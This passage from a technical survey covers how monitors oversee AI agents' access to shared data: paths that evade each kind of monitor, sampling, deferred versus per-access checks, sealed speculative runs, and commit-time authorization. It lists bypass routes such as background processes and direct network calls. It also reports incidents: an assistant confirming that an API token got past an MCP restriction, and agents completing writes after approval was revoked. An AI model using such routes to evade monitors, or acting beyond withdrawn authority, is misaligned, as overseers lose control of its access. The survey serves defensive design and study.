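A kernel monitor's refusals can also confuse the agent. In a test without ActPlane's explanations, the agent received only a generic error and complied after 31.4% of detections, compared with 97.7% when it received an explanation.

A designer can close most routes instead of watching them all. In *Kairos*'s design, the agent runs in an isolated environment, and its only channel to the outside passes through the monitor. If the isolation holds, coverage doesn't depend on whether the agent uses a tool, a script or something else. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists routes to look for, including retries, alternative login credentials, direct calls to a service, shell commands and background workers. It notes that a trial in which the monitor only observes can reveal missing routes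 but can't show that the monitor would have stopped anything. It also reports that its own research version doesn't achieve complete mediation against a hostile holder of an access token.

### Measuring coverage with guardscope

The monitor's own log can't provide the total number of accesses, the denominator of the coverage fraction, because it omits the accesses that the monitor missed. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) address this by comparing a monitor's log with a separate kernel record. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of monitors, ranging from no monitor to one in the kernel. From each arrangement's design, they work out which paths it would check.

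| Path | Gateway for HTTP tools | Gateway for all tools, other network traffic blocked | Inside the agent program | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool that works only in the agent's memory | no | no | yes | no |
| 2. File or network operation made directly by the agent program | no | no | no | yes |
| 3. Shell command or other subprocess | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4. Direct network connection | no | blocked | no | yes |
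| 5. Intermediary on the same machine, such as a local database | no | no | no | yes |
| 6. Tool server reached over HTTP | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7. Tool server reached through input and output pipes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 8. Tool server reached through another local channel | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 9. Tool that calls a second tool server | depends | depends | no | yes |
| 10. Task given to another agent | depends | depends | depends | yes |
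| 11. Job given to a scheduler | no | no | no | depends |
| 12. Process that keeps running in the background | no | no | no | yes |
| 13. Model output acted on without a tool call | no | depends | no | yes |
| 14. Protocol request other than a tool call | depends | depends | no | yes |
| 15. Request from a tool server back to the agent | no | no | no | yes |

The "inside the agent program" column covers three of the eight arrangements: the agent's own permission system, that system combined with a gateway, and a policy engine in the agent program. Another arrangement adds a network block to the simple HTTP gateway. The block stops path 4 and may stop path 13, but it isn't certain to check any additional path.

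Path 14 is especially relevant to shared stores because MCP's `resources/read` request fetches data without a tool call. If the firm offers its passages through `resources/read`, a monitor that checks only tool calls could miss ordinary reads of the store.

No arrangement outside the kernel covers paths 2, 5, 11, 12 and 15. Adding a gateway to an agent's permission system therefore gives the firm more information about some requests, but doesn't cover any more paths. Toyoda and colleagues developed their list of paths in discussions with two AI models and don't prove that it is complete.

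The static stage of the two-stage guardscope framework examines a monitor's source code and predicts which paths it can check, citing specific files as evidence. The researchers applied it to dozens of product configurations, most of which they did not run. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level monitor.

In the measured stage, guardscope runs 15 fixed actions through a real agent program. It replays them from a script instead of using a language model, so every run attempts the same actions. Before measurement starts, the monitor has to refuse a test action, so that a monitor still starting up isn't mistaken for one that was bypassed. A kernel sensor, Tracee, then records what happened. An action that took effect without a recorded decision from the monitor counts as a bypass. If the monitor records a denial, the sensor has to confirm that the action didn't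 happen.

| Arrangement | Monitor tested | Checked | Blocked by the network | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tools | Microsoft's agent-os-kernel; agentgateway | HTTP tool calls only | 0 | the rest |
| The same, other network traffic blocked | agent-os-kernel | HTTP tool calls only | 2 | the rest |
| Gateway for all tools, other network traffic blocked | agent-os-kernel | 7 | 2 | 6 |
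| Agent's permission system | that of Pi, an agent program | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Permission system and gateway | Pi and agent-os-kernel | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Policy engine in the agent program | Pi's own | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Kernel | ActPlane | 7 | 0 | 8 |

Each monitor checked seven of the 15 actions (47%), but they didn't all check the same seven. The monitors inside the agent program checked the seven tool calls and missed every direct file write, process start, network connection and use of credentials. ActPlane missed all seven tool calls and checked seven of the other eight actions. Together, the two kinds would have checked 14 actions, all except a network message sent by UDP, which ActPlane didn't monitor.

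An access that the network block prevents never happens, so it belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the coverage fraction. Coverage for the gateway that handled all tools was therefore 7 out of 13, or 54%.

The kernel result is well below the 13 paths in the first table, which are the paths a kernel monitor could check if its developers covered every relevant operation. ActPlane covers only some of those operations, and it failed to load on two other kernel versions that the researchers tried.

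A firm's coverage in normal use depends on how often its agents take each path, so these percentages don't estimate it. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 are untested. The counts stayed the same when the researchers repeated the HTTP gateway test with a second agent program, OpenClaw. For Mara's firm, the more serious limitation is that guardscope counts actions rather than objects. A search could count as checked even if the passages it returned went unchecked.

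### Gaps in deployed systems

Developers have missed access paths even in carefully reviewed software. *Enforcing Authorization Policies using Transactional Memory Introspection* (Birgisson, Dhawan and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from the Linux kernel. The function `vfs_read` checked permission before reading a file. Another function, `page_cache_read`, also read files but had no check of its own, because its developers expected other code to have done the checking. This assumption could fail when a program had *mapped* a file, which let it read the file as if it were part of its own memory. If the program touched a part that wasn't loaded yet, the kernel called `page_cache_read`, which fetched the data without checking permission.

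The developers who added Linux's security checks had to find the right places for them by hand, and the work took almost two years. Birgisson and colleagues propose triggering the check automatically whenever an object is added to the list of data that a group of operations has read or written. Placing checks by hand still leads to missed ones. A 2024 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE 2024 47745*, describes a Linux memory-mapping function that lacked its security check. The gap, since fixed, could let a program bypass a rule against memory that is both writable and executable.

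Microsoft Copilot had a similar failure in early 2026. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that Copilot's chat feature could read and summarise messages in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, despite confidentiality labels and a data-loss policy that should have blocked access. Microsoft detected the fault on 21 January and began deploying a fix in early February. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected.

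Turner's *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* reports that Microsoft blamed a code error and said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The policy could still have failed, because it allowed the user to read these emails but not the assistant. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether Copilot skipped the label check in the two folders or ran it and got the wrong result. A skipped check seems more likely to me, because the same labels worked in the inbox. TechInformed notes that the public incident records don't show how many organisations or emails were affected.

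A firm can also leave a second connection open. In another incident in TechRadar's article, a company's MCP connection appeared to keep an assistant out of internal pages on Confluence, a documentation system. An employee asked whether an API token, a credential for direct access, would also get in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The account comes from NordLayer, a vendor whose monitoring product uncovered the incident, and the article doesn't name the company involved, so outsiders can't easily verify it.

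Varsafe's documentation warns that the permissions a user grants to an agent's MCP connection don't apply to Varsafe's command-line program, which uses whatever credential is on the machine. Moving the check to the store would let one monitor cover both connections. But if the agent uses the user's own token, the store may treat the request as the user's and allow it.

### Checking a random sample

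If each check is slow or expensive, a firm might check only a random share of accesses. Suppose the monitor checks each access with probability *p*. A single violation escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* violations all escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 5, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. It takes 29 violations to raise the chance above 95%.

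Sampling can detect violations but does little to prevent them. Even if the monitor blocks every violation it samples, an average of 4.5 out of five still go through. An attacker who needs only one read of the redundancy plan succeeds 90% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the monitor recognises every violation it checks. If it recognises only 80% of them, the effective *p* falls to 0.08 and the chance of catching at least one of five falls to 34%. The samples must also be independent. If the firm picks whole sessions at random and all five violations happen in one session, the chance is 10%. If the assistant reads the plan by a path that the monitor can't see, *p* is zero, and the monitor won't catch any of those reads, however many there are.

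## Checking at each access, at the end, or in parallel

Sampling saves time by leaving some accesses unchecked. A monitor can also save time by changing when it checks, while still checking every access. With a *per-access check*, also called eager, Mara's assistant waits for a decision before each read or write. With a *deferred check*, also called lazy, the monitor records the access, lets the assistant continue, and decides before the work takes effect. With an *overlapped check*, the monitor decides while the assistant works, and the work takes effect only after both have finished. A check made after the work takes effect is an audit, because it can no longer block anything.

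Checking at the end or in parallel is useful only if the system can hold back the assistant's work until the check finishes and discard it if access is denied. Databases already do this with transactions.

### Transactions

A *transaction* is a group of reads and writes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. Suppose the assistant is moving €40,000 from one line of a shared budget to another. If it crashes after subtracting the money from the first line and before adding it to the second, the budget is €40,000 short. In a transaction, the database keeps both new values private until the assistant has finished. At the *commit*, both values take effect and become visible to everyone else. If something goes wrong before then, a *rollback* restores both lines to their old values.

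Transactions also keep people who work at the same time from overwriting each other's changes. Suppose a total in the shared notes is 100, and Mara's assistant has to add 10 while Ben's has to add 20. Without transactions, both can read 100. If Mara's assistant writes 110 and Ben's then writes 120, her 10 is lost.

To prevent this, the system records what each transaction reads in a *read set* and what it writes in a *write set*. Two transactions conflict if they use the same object at the same time and at least one of them changes it. Here both have read and written the total, so the system lets one commit and rolls back the other. The rolled-back transaction then runs again, reads the new total and arrives at 130.

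*Software transactional memory* applies the same idea to data in a program's own memory. A server usually handles many requests at once, each in its own *thread*, a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others and shares their memory. The programmer marks a block of code as a transaction, and the runtime, the software that the program runs on, keeps the read and write sets.

### Authorization from the read and write sets

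These sets contain much of what a reference monitor needs. They list every shared object that a transaction has touched, even when the access happened deep inside some other function, and the runtime has to keep them accurate anyway or it would miss conflicts. The automatic checks that Birgisson and colleagues proposed, in a design called Transactional Memory Introspection (TMI), rely on this bookkeeping. For Mara's cost estimate, the code might look like this:

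```
transaction [mara] {
  plan   = read(redundancy_plan)
  salary = read(payroll_07)
  write(draft_estimate, cost(plan, salary))
}
```

The name in brackets is the principal whose permissions apply. As the block runs, the runtime adds the plan and the payroll passage to the read set and the draft to the write set, and each addition invokes the monitor. The monitor calls an *authorization manager*, which translates the low-level access into the policy's terms. In a server for student grades, for example, a read of a record's `grade` field becomes a check of whether this person may look up this grade.

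When the block ends, TMI validates the transaction and then authorizes it before committing. Validation looks for conflicts with other transactions, and a transaction that loses a conflict rolls back and runs again. Authorization succeeds only if the policy allows every access. If the policy forbids even one, TMI rolls back the whole transaction and returns an error without retrying.

The rollback saves programmers some difficult work. In an ordinary server, they must write code to undo the first two steps of a request in case the policy refuses the third. Birgisson and colleagues cite an IBM survey in which error handling made up as much as two thirds of a program's code. TMI's rollback can also cover the monitor's own records. If Mara's assistant is allowed to post five notes a day and a transaction fails after posting one, the rollback also subtracts that note from the day's count.

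In per-access mode, the monitor finishes each check before the transaction continues. In deferred mode, it logs the inputs of each check and runs all the checks at the end of the transaction. In overlapped mode, it sends the inputs to a second thread, which runs the checks while the transaction continues. The transaction waits for that thread to finish before committing.

Some checks have to be made immediately because the program's next step depends on the result. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a program that archives a folder and should skip any file it isn't allowed to read. It needs the result to decide whether to skip the file, so TMI evaluates such explicit queries immediately. Mara's assistant often needs an immediate result too, because if it is refused access to a figure, it should look for the figure elsewhere.

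### The log that deferral needs

The read and write sets aren't enough for a deferred check, because objects can change before the check runs. Suppose an assistant reads the plan while it is labeled "confidential", then changes the label to "public" later in the same transaction. A check at the end that looked up the current label would allow the read. TMI therefore copies the security details of each access into an immutable log at the time of the access.

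Unlike a set, the log also keeps the order of accesses. A rule against posting to the shared notes after reading the plan depends on which came first. Order also matters for recognising some operations. In a chat server that the researchers adapted, joining a room means reading the room's list of users and then changing a field in the user's own record. They call such a pattern a *fingerprint*, and the monitor searches the log for it.

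TMI's guarantee covers only code inside transactions. Most runtimes of this kind don't detect accesses outside them, so a server may have to wrap all its request handling in transactions. *An implementation and semantics for transactional memory introspection in Haskell* (2009) formally defined the design and resolved ambiguities in the original implementation's behaviour.

### What each mode cost on four servers

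Birgisson and colleagues converted four Java servers totaling nearly 55,000 lines of code. GradeSheet manages student grades, Tar packs and unpacks file archives, FreeCS is a chat server, and WeirdX manages screen windows for other programs. All four used DSTM2, a transactional memory library from Sun. The percentages below compare each mode of TMI with the same server on DSTM2 without TMI.

| Server | Original | DSTM2 without TMI | Per-access | Deferred | Overlapped |
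|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradeSheet, one request | 398 µs | 451 µs | +0.3% | +1.4% | +54% |
| Tar, 10,000 empty files | 4.96 s | 15.40 s | −1.0% | +9.5% | −15.8% |
| FreeCS, adding a user to a forum | 321 µs | 3,907 µs | +40% | +4.3% | +8.6% |
| WeirdX, creating windows | 0.23 ms | 6.40 ms | 10.8 times the baseline | +21% | +11% |

Per-access checks added the least overhead on GradeSheet, deferred checks on FreeCS, and overlapped checks on Tar and WeirdX. GradeSheet's requests are short and its checks simple, so deferring or overlapping the checks saves little time. Overlapping also adds overhead because the monitor starts a new thread for every transaction, which on GradeSheet added about 240 microseconds to a request that took 451.

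Tar has long transactions and slow checks. Java decides whether code may open a file by inspecting the chain of functions that led to the request, and Tar triggers this check for thousands of files. A second thread can do most of that work while the first builds the archive. The server got faster because the version without TMI already ran these checks in its main thread, so TMI moved existing work to another thread rather than adding new work. Deferring the checks saved no time because the server still had to run all of them after finishing the archive, and it also had to copy the details of each access into the log. The 1% gain for per-access checks wasn't statistically significant.

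Per-access checks were slow on FreeCS and WeirdX because the monitor had to test for a fingerprint match at every relevant access, whereas a deferred check could search the completed log once. The WeirdX benchmark creates several hundred windows, and each one required matching and a policy lookup, which explains the tenfold slowdown. WeirdX's figures also include the full overhead of enforcing a policy, because the original server enforced none. The other three servers already had some access checks in the version used for comparison.

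In most cases, the library slowed programs much more than the checks did. DSTM2 alone made GradeSheet 13% slower, Tar about three times slower, FreeCS about 12 times slower and WeirdX about 28 times slower. Even with overlapped checks, Tar took 2.6 times as long as the original. Birgisson and colleagues attribute this to DSTM2 being a research prototype without compiler support, and expected later systems to do better. The results are therefore good evidence about how the three modes compare, but they don't show that TMI would slow an ordinary server by only a few percent. The conversion also took around 860 code changes for FreeCS and 4,800 for WeirdX, most of them needed only because of the library.

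### When transactions have to run again

None of these tests included conflicts or refusals. In a separate experiment on GradeSheet, the researchers varied the chance of a transaction losing a conflict and having to rerun between 0 and 50%, with 5% of requests failing an access check. Per-access checks were faster when conflicts were rare, because they don't need a log. Deferred checks became faster as conflicts grew more common, because they run only on attempts that have passed validation, while per-access checks run again on every attempt. The researchers also built a monitor that measures conditions and switches between the two modes, and it kept to the faster one.

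Birgisson and colleagues don't give a formula for the crossover, but a simplified one, derived here, explains it. Suppose a transaction makes *n* accesses, each check costs *c*, copying an access into the log costs *m*, and each attempt has a probability *x* of losing a conflict. The expected number of attempts is 1 + *x* + *x*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *x*). The expected costs are then

per-access: *nc*/(1 − *x*)

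deferred: *nm*/(1 − *x*) + *nc*

Deferral is cheaper when the second cost is below the first. Multiplying both by (1 − *x*)/*n* gives *m* + *c*(1 − *x*) < *c*, which simplifies to

*xc* > *m*

Here *xc* is the average amount of checking per access that a per-access monitor wastes on a failed attempt, and *m* is the price of avoiding it. If a check costs 100 microseconds and a log entry costs 5, deferral becomes cheaper once more than 5% of attempts fail. For ten accesses, the costs in microseconds are:

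| Chance of a retry | Per-access | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| 5% | 1,053 | 1,053 |
| 20% | 1,250 | 1,063 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,100 |

The formula assumes that an attempt makes all its accesses before the runtime detects the conflict. If the runtime detects conflicts earlier, a per-access monitor wastes fewer checks. The formula also assumes that a check has the same overhead in both modes, which wasn't true of FreeCS and WeirdX.

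Per-access checks do better when the policy refuses a transaction, because they stop forbidden work early. Suppose the policy forbids the second of ten accesses, and each access involves 1,000 microseconds of other work. A per-access monitor stops after two checks and one completed access, which takes 1,200 microseconds. A deferred monitor lets all ten accesses run, logs them, and finds the violation at its second check, which takes 10,250 microseconds in total. With a 20% chance of a retry, deferral saves about 188 microseconds on each permitted transaction. If refused transactions never need a retry, the extra time spent on them cancels that saving once the policy refuses about 2% of transactions.

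A late refusal wastes more work for an AI agent, because the agent usually calls a model between accesses. If each of ten steps takes three seconds and the second is forbidden, a check at the end wastes nine steps, or 27 seconds, plus the cost of the model calls. The agent also loses the chance to respond to the refusal by trying a permitted route.

### What has to be true for a late check to work

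The security argument for deferral is that the result should be the same as if the monitor had checked each access in time. It rests on four premises:

1. The log is complete. It contains every access and everything needed to decide on it.
2. Nothing leaves before the verdict. No person or program outside the transaction receives anything that depends on an unchecked access.
3. The system can undo every effect of the transaction.
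4. The late verdict is the same as the verdict due at the moment of the access.

If all four hold, a forbidden transaction wastes some time but changes nothing else. They can hold for an ordinary database write. Suppose Mara's assistant changes a figure in a budget table that she may read but not edit. The change goes through the database engine, which can log it. Other users still see the old figure as long as the database hides uncommitted writes, and a rollback discards the new one. A check at the end will reach the same verdict as a check at the time of access if the log contains copies of the relevant labels and permissions. An administrator might withdraw a permission before the commit, however, and whether the permissions at access or at commit should count is a separate question.

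Even here, a write can have effects outside the database. If changing the figure also sends an email to the budget's owner, a rollback won't retrieve the email, so the system has to hold it until the transaction commits. The researchers had to make a similar change to WeirdX, so that it stored its screen output during a transaction and displayed it only afterwards.

Suppose Ben asks about staffing costs, and his assistant uses a *hosted model*, which runs on another company's servers. The search returns the redundancy plan, and the monitor defers its check. The store can log the read completely, so the first premise may still hold. But the assistant has to send the plan to the model's provider before the model can read it, so the text leaves the firm. If the assistant displays its answer as the model writes it, Ben may also read part of the plan before the verdict arrives. The system can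 delete the answer and clear the model's context, but it can't make Ben forget what he read or be sure that the provider has kept no copy.

A fixed rule might give the same verdict at the end as it would have at the time of access, but a model acting as judge can change its verdict between attempts, as Claude Code's Auto Mode did. A judge that reads the log at the end also reads what the assistant wrote after the forbidden access, and planted instructions might have led the assistant to write something misleading. In Ben's case, though, even a correct verdict would come too late.

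Birgisson and colleagues considered deferred and overlapped checks better suited to integrity, meaning protection against wrongful changes, than to policies "where confidentiality is critical". They were concerned about narrower leaks than the one to a model provider. Work that runs ahead of its check can reveal information indirectly, for example through its timing. Some runtimes also write new values straight into shared memory, where code outside the transaction can read them before a rollback.

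### Discarding a sealed run

A defender of deferred checking could reply that the transaction should include whatever reads the data. If the reader and its outputs stay in a sealed environment until the check finishes, the system can discard the whole environment when it finds a violation, so the forbidden read has no lasting effect.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses sealed runs of this kind for coding agents, though the aim is speed. Coding agents spend much of their time waiting for tools such as test suites. TomasuLLM uses that time for *speculative execution*, which means doing work before knowing whether it will be needed. A small model predicts the agent's next tool call, and another model predicts its result so that the first can predict further ahead.

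Each guessed call runs in a private *copy-on-write overlay*, which stores file changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files unchanged. The system blocks network messages and tracks which files the call reads, including files it looked for and didn't find. If the system can't track a call's reads or hold back its effects, it doesn't run that call ahead of time.

When the main agent reaches that point, TomasuLLM checks that the agent wants the same call, that the files the call read haven't changed, that its output is intact, and that its changes still apply. If so, it publishes the result. Otherwise it discards the overlay and runs the call normally. It accepted only 42% of the guesses in one evaluation, but agents still worked 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three benchmarks. The researchers audited 4,010 of these decisions and found no wrongly accepted results, which puts the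 error rate below 0.075% with 95% confidence. They also introduced 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that changed after the call had read it, and the system let none of them through.

These tests check whether an early result is correct, not whether the agent was allowed to obtain it. A firm could add permission as a further condition for publishing. TomasuLLM gives the main model a tool's real output only after validation, and bases further guesses on predicted output. A guessed call might therefore open the redundancy plan without any model reading it. The permission check would then come after the tool read the plan but before the model did. The system would have to discard its trace as well as the overlay, because the trace records what the tool returned.

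This wouldn't let the model itself work on the plan before the verdict. To do that, the model would have to run inside the seal, on machines the firm controls, and nothing it writes could reach a screen or another system. If access were refused, the firm would then have to delete the model's context and any intermediate results stored for reuse. A hosted model is outside the seal because it runs on machines the firm doesn't control. Even a fully sealed run can leak a little, since Ben might notice that a question about redundancies takes longer or fails more often than others.

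Sealing also takes time. In Yu and colleagues' measurements, creating an overlay took 0.08 seconds for a call that only reads and 3 to 5.5 seconds for one that needs its own copy of the data. Committing or discarding the result took 0.5 to 5 seconds. A firm that wants to seal a run only to avoid waiting for access checks should first measure how long those checks take.

### How long checks take in current agents

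The published times range from about a microsecond to 15 seconds, partly because the researchers timed different things. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) tests a monitor that compares each tool call with fixed rules and allows it, refuses it or asks the user. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a monitor that starts with fixed rules and passes unclear cases to a *classifier*, a small model trained to sort text into categories, and then to a model judge. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the agent must express each action in formal logic, and a solver proves whether the action would break a rule.

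| Source | Kind of check | Time | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Fixed rules about attributes | 0.0011 ms on average | the decision |
| Aravind | Fixed rules | 0.198 ms on average, 0.745 ms at most | the decision, but not the user's answer or the tool's work |
| Fokou | Fixed rules | median under 1 ms | the decision |
| Wu and colleagues | Logical proof | 0.44 ms on average | the solver, but not the model's work in expressing the action |
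| Fokou | Classifier | median 1.9 s | the classifier and the start-up of the software that runs it |
| Fokou | Model judge | median 2.1 s, above 4.7 s in 1% of cases | a call to Claude Haiku 4.5 over the network |
| Wu and colleagues | Model judge | 15.2 s on average | writing out the full judgement |

The classifier's time is misleading because, according to Fokou, most of it is start-up. Fokou says this type of classifier normally takes between 10 and 50 milliseconds, but the expected improvement has not yet been measured. The two judges used different models and wrote different amounts, so the gap between 2.1 and 15.2 seconds mostly reflects how the researchers set them up. Wu and colleagues' solver appears about 35,000 times faster than their judge, but its time excludes the step in which a model turns the action into logic.

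A fast check can also miss an attack that is spread across several actions. In Wu and colleagues' test, an agent had a spending limit of 500 and tried to exceed it through several smaller transfers. The attribute rules checked each transfer separately, so they often let the attack through. The solver kept a running total and made no errors in this small test. The model judge's accuracy ranged from 43% to 100%, depending on which model acted as the agent.

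The delay for a whole task also depends on how often the monitor checks and what the agent does after a refusal. In *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a model judge read the full conversation before every tool call that would change data. In 200 simulated conversations with an airline's customer service agent, the judge ran between 247 and 315 times, depending on the model, or roughly one and a half times per conversation. On tasks that required a change, conversations also grew by 1.7 to 3.8 turns, from a baseline of 18 to 23, as agents fixed what the judge had objected to. Those extra turns may well have taken longer than the checks. But the share of tasks that agents completed correctly in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points.

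Kang and colleagues limit the number of checks by letting every read-only call through. This is reasonable for an airline agent that might issue a wrongful refund, but it would not keep the redundancy plan out of a model's context.

### Choosing a mode for each access

Suppose Mara's estimate takes 40 reads. At Aravind's average of 0.2 milliseconds per check, checking each access adds 8 milliseconds. The assistant spends far longer on a single model call, so deferring these checks would save no time that Mara could notice and would expose the firm to the risks of a late verdict. Whether Mara may read a given passage usually depends on a fixed rule. A monitor that must query a remote directory about group memberships will take longer, but it would have to be thousands of times slower before its delay was comparable to a model judge's. Forty calls to such a judge would add 84 seconds at Fokou's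 median, or about ten minutes at Wu and colleagues' average.

Deferral is attractive when a decision needs a slow judge and the system can hold the work. Deciding whether a draft note reveals something from the plan needs such a judge, because a fixed rule can't recognise a paraphrase. The assistant can write the note in Mara's private folder while the judge reads it, and the system can hold the post to the shared notes until the verdict. If the writing takes 60 seconds and the judging takes 20, per-access checks would bring the total to 80 seconds, while overlapped checks would keep it only slightly above 60. A single check at the end could reduce the judge's work, because it would read the finished note once instead of every edit. Deferral worked well on FreeCS for much the same reason.

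The firm therefore has to compare the time it saves with the harm that a rollback couldn't repair. That harm is close to zero for a draft that nobody else can open. Fokou's system extends rollback to ordinary files by copying a file before an agent overwrites or deletes it, so the user can restore the old version. It can't reverse emails, published messages or requests to outside services, so the check has to come before those actions.

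*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a similar division for agents in regulated industries. The monitor enforces hard limits before or during an action, and may check softer ones during or after it. When a person must decide, the time allowed for an answer depends on how long the action can be undone. If Mara has to approve a note that the assistant has already posted, and the notes server emails new posts to Ben every ten minutes, she has at most ten minutes to reject it.

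## When permission changes before a write takes effect

At 10:00, Mara approves an edit that her assistant has drafted for the shared budget, and the monitor confirms that she may make it. At 10:05, an administrator moves her to another project and withdraws her access. The assistant has been waiting for a slow payroll query, so its write doesn't reach the database until 10:10. If nothing checks her permission again, the database accepts a change from someone who lost access five minutes earlier.

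Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, in which a program checks a condition and then acts on the result after the condition has changed. Deferring the check doesn't prevent this by itself, because a check against a logged copy of Mara's permissions from 10:00 will still allow the write. The permissions that matter are those in force when a write takes effect or, for a read, when the text enters the model's context.

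Permissions can also change between the check and the write in ordinary programs, but these programs often do both within a millisecond. An agent calls a model between steps, waits for tools, and may wait much longer for a person's approval. If one relevant permission change happens at a random moment in an eight-hour day, the chance that it falls in a one-millisecond gap is about 1 in 29 million, compared with 1 in 48 for a ten-minute gap. An attacker can raise that chance by planting text that makes the agent run extra searches, which lengthens the gap.

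### Stale data, permissions and approvals

Three things can go out of date during the gap, and each can do so alone.

If the assistant reads that the redundancy plan covers 40 people, Mara approves an estimate for 40, and the personnel department then corrects the number to 35, only the data has changed. Mara still has permission to edit the budget and hasn't withdrawn her approval, but the estimate is wrong. In the 10:05 example, only the permission changes, and the budget and the approval record stay the same. If Mara instead rereads the draft at 10:05 and withdraws her approval, only the approval changes. She still has access and nobody has changed the budget, so checks of her permissions and of the data both pass.

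An approval can also fail to cover a write when nothing has changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, all since fixed, for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved running it. In the other 12, the product did something beyond what the user had approved, as when Cursor's installation dialog hid part of the command. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't indicate how common such faults are in general.

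### Evidence at the moment of commit

Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, under which a write takes effect only if one complete, current justification covers exactly that write. A justification can have five parts:

| Evidence | What it establishes for Mara's edit | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Her approval is still live and names this edit | The approval service |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold, such as the 40 people | The service that owns each fact |
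| Dependencies | Earlier steps have finished, such as a second person's sign-off | The approval service or the program coordinating the task |
| Binding | The target, operation and content match what she approved | The budget database |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled this run of the assistant | The program coordinating the task |

The firm would also have to list Mara's own access to the budget as a premise. Otherwise, her approval would still count after she lost that access. Each service signs its statement, and a trusted program collects the statements directly, so the assistant can't invent them. A monitor called CommitGate then looks for a complete justification and, if it finds one, passes the write to the *sink*, the component that makes the change permanent. Here the sink is the budget database, which checks again as it writes.

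The second check and the write have to be one atomic step, so that Mara's approval can't change between them. If the database checks her approval and writes two milliseconds later, she can still cancel in between. A lock on the approval record prevents this. Her cancellation then comes either before the check, and the database refuses the write, or after the write, which she had approved when it took effect.

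The five parts must also belong together. Suppose Mara gave approval 3 for version 7 of the budget and never withdrew it. The budget then moved to version 8, for which she gave approval 4 and later cancelled it. A monitor that checks each requirement separately could take the live grant from approval 3 and the current version number from approval 4, and accept a write that no live approval covers. With *J* for a justification and *s* for a required part, the correct rule and the faulty one are

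correct: ∃*J* ∀*s* valid(*J*, *s*)

faulty: ∀*s* ∃*J* valid(*J*, *s*)

The correct rule requires every part of a single justification to be valid. CommitGate enforces this by requiring each signed statement to name the justification it belongs to. This prevents the error in the faulty rule, which accepts valid parts from different justifications.

Often the approvals and the budget are in separate services, and a lock in one can't prevent changes in the other. The approval service then issues a *reservation*, a single-use permit for this exact edit, and the database uses it up as it writes. If the reservation lasts for a time *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time, the write can happen at most *τ* + 2*ε* after the approval service issued the permit. Mara still can't stop the write by cancelling during that period, but the period is perhaps a second instead of ten minutes.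 If the firm makes *τ* too short, reservations expire before the database can use them. In one test with 16 simultaneous workers, the median delay before using a reservation was 342 milliseconds, and almost all 100-millisecond reservations expired before use.

### What happened when authority changed

Santos-Grueiro tested four defences on three small systems. Each defence faced 24 cases, and in half of them the write had a valid justification.

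| Defence | Authorized completions | Unauthorized commits | Safe refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Recheck the data just before writing | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Full check inside the write | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| CommitGate, then the full check inside the write | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The recheck missed forged evidence and every change made after it ran. CommitGate was no safer than a sink that already did the full check, though it could report which evidence was missing. It added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Proofs in Lean show that every write through a sink that does the full check has a valid justification, provided that the firm's policy lists every relevant fact and no write can bypass the sink.

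Another study tested whether agents would notice the change themselves. The prompt told five models to write only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each of 36 runs per condition, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The table gives the runs in which an unprotected agent completed the task without authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
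|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. GPT-5.6 Sol did well with the status tool because it almost always called it after the change, while Sonnet did so in only a third of runs. The "no signal" column is partly unfair to the models because in many of those runs no tool could have revealed the change. There were no unauthorized writes with a protected sink, but this result was guaranteed because the sink and the scorer applied the same rule.

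A more careful model wouldn't always help, because the model may not get another turn before the write. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then run the approved call without rechecking anything. In a test where the facts changed during the pause, it carried out all 28 writes without authority and without giving the model another turn. Ordinary benchmarks can miss the problem. When Santos-Grueiro revoked permission just before the write in three customer service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, four of the five models made the change every time. The official scorer still gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

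### Which changes should stop a write

A busy store changes every second, and most of the changes have nothing to do with Mara's edit. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three guards that a database can apply as it writes. The first refuses the write if anything in the store has changed since the agent read from it, the second if the record the agent read has changed, and the third if a required condition no longer holds.

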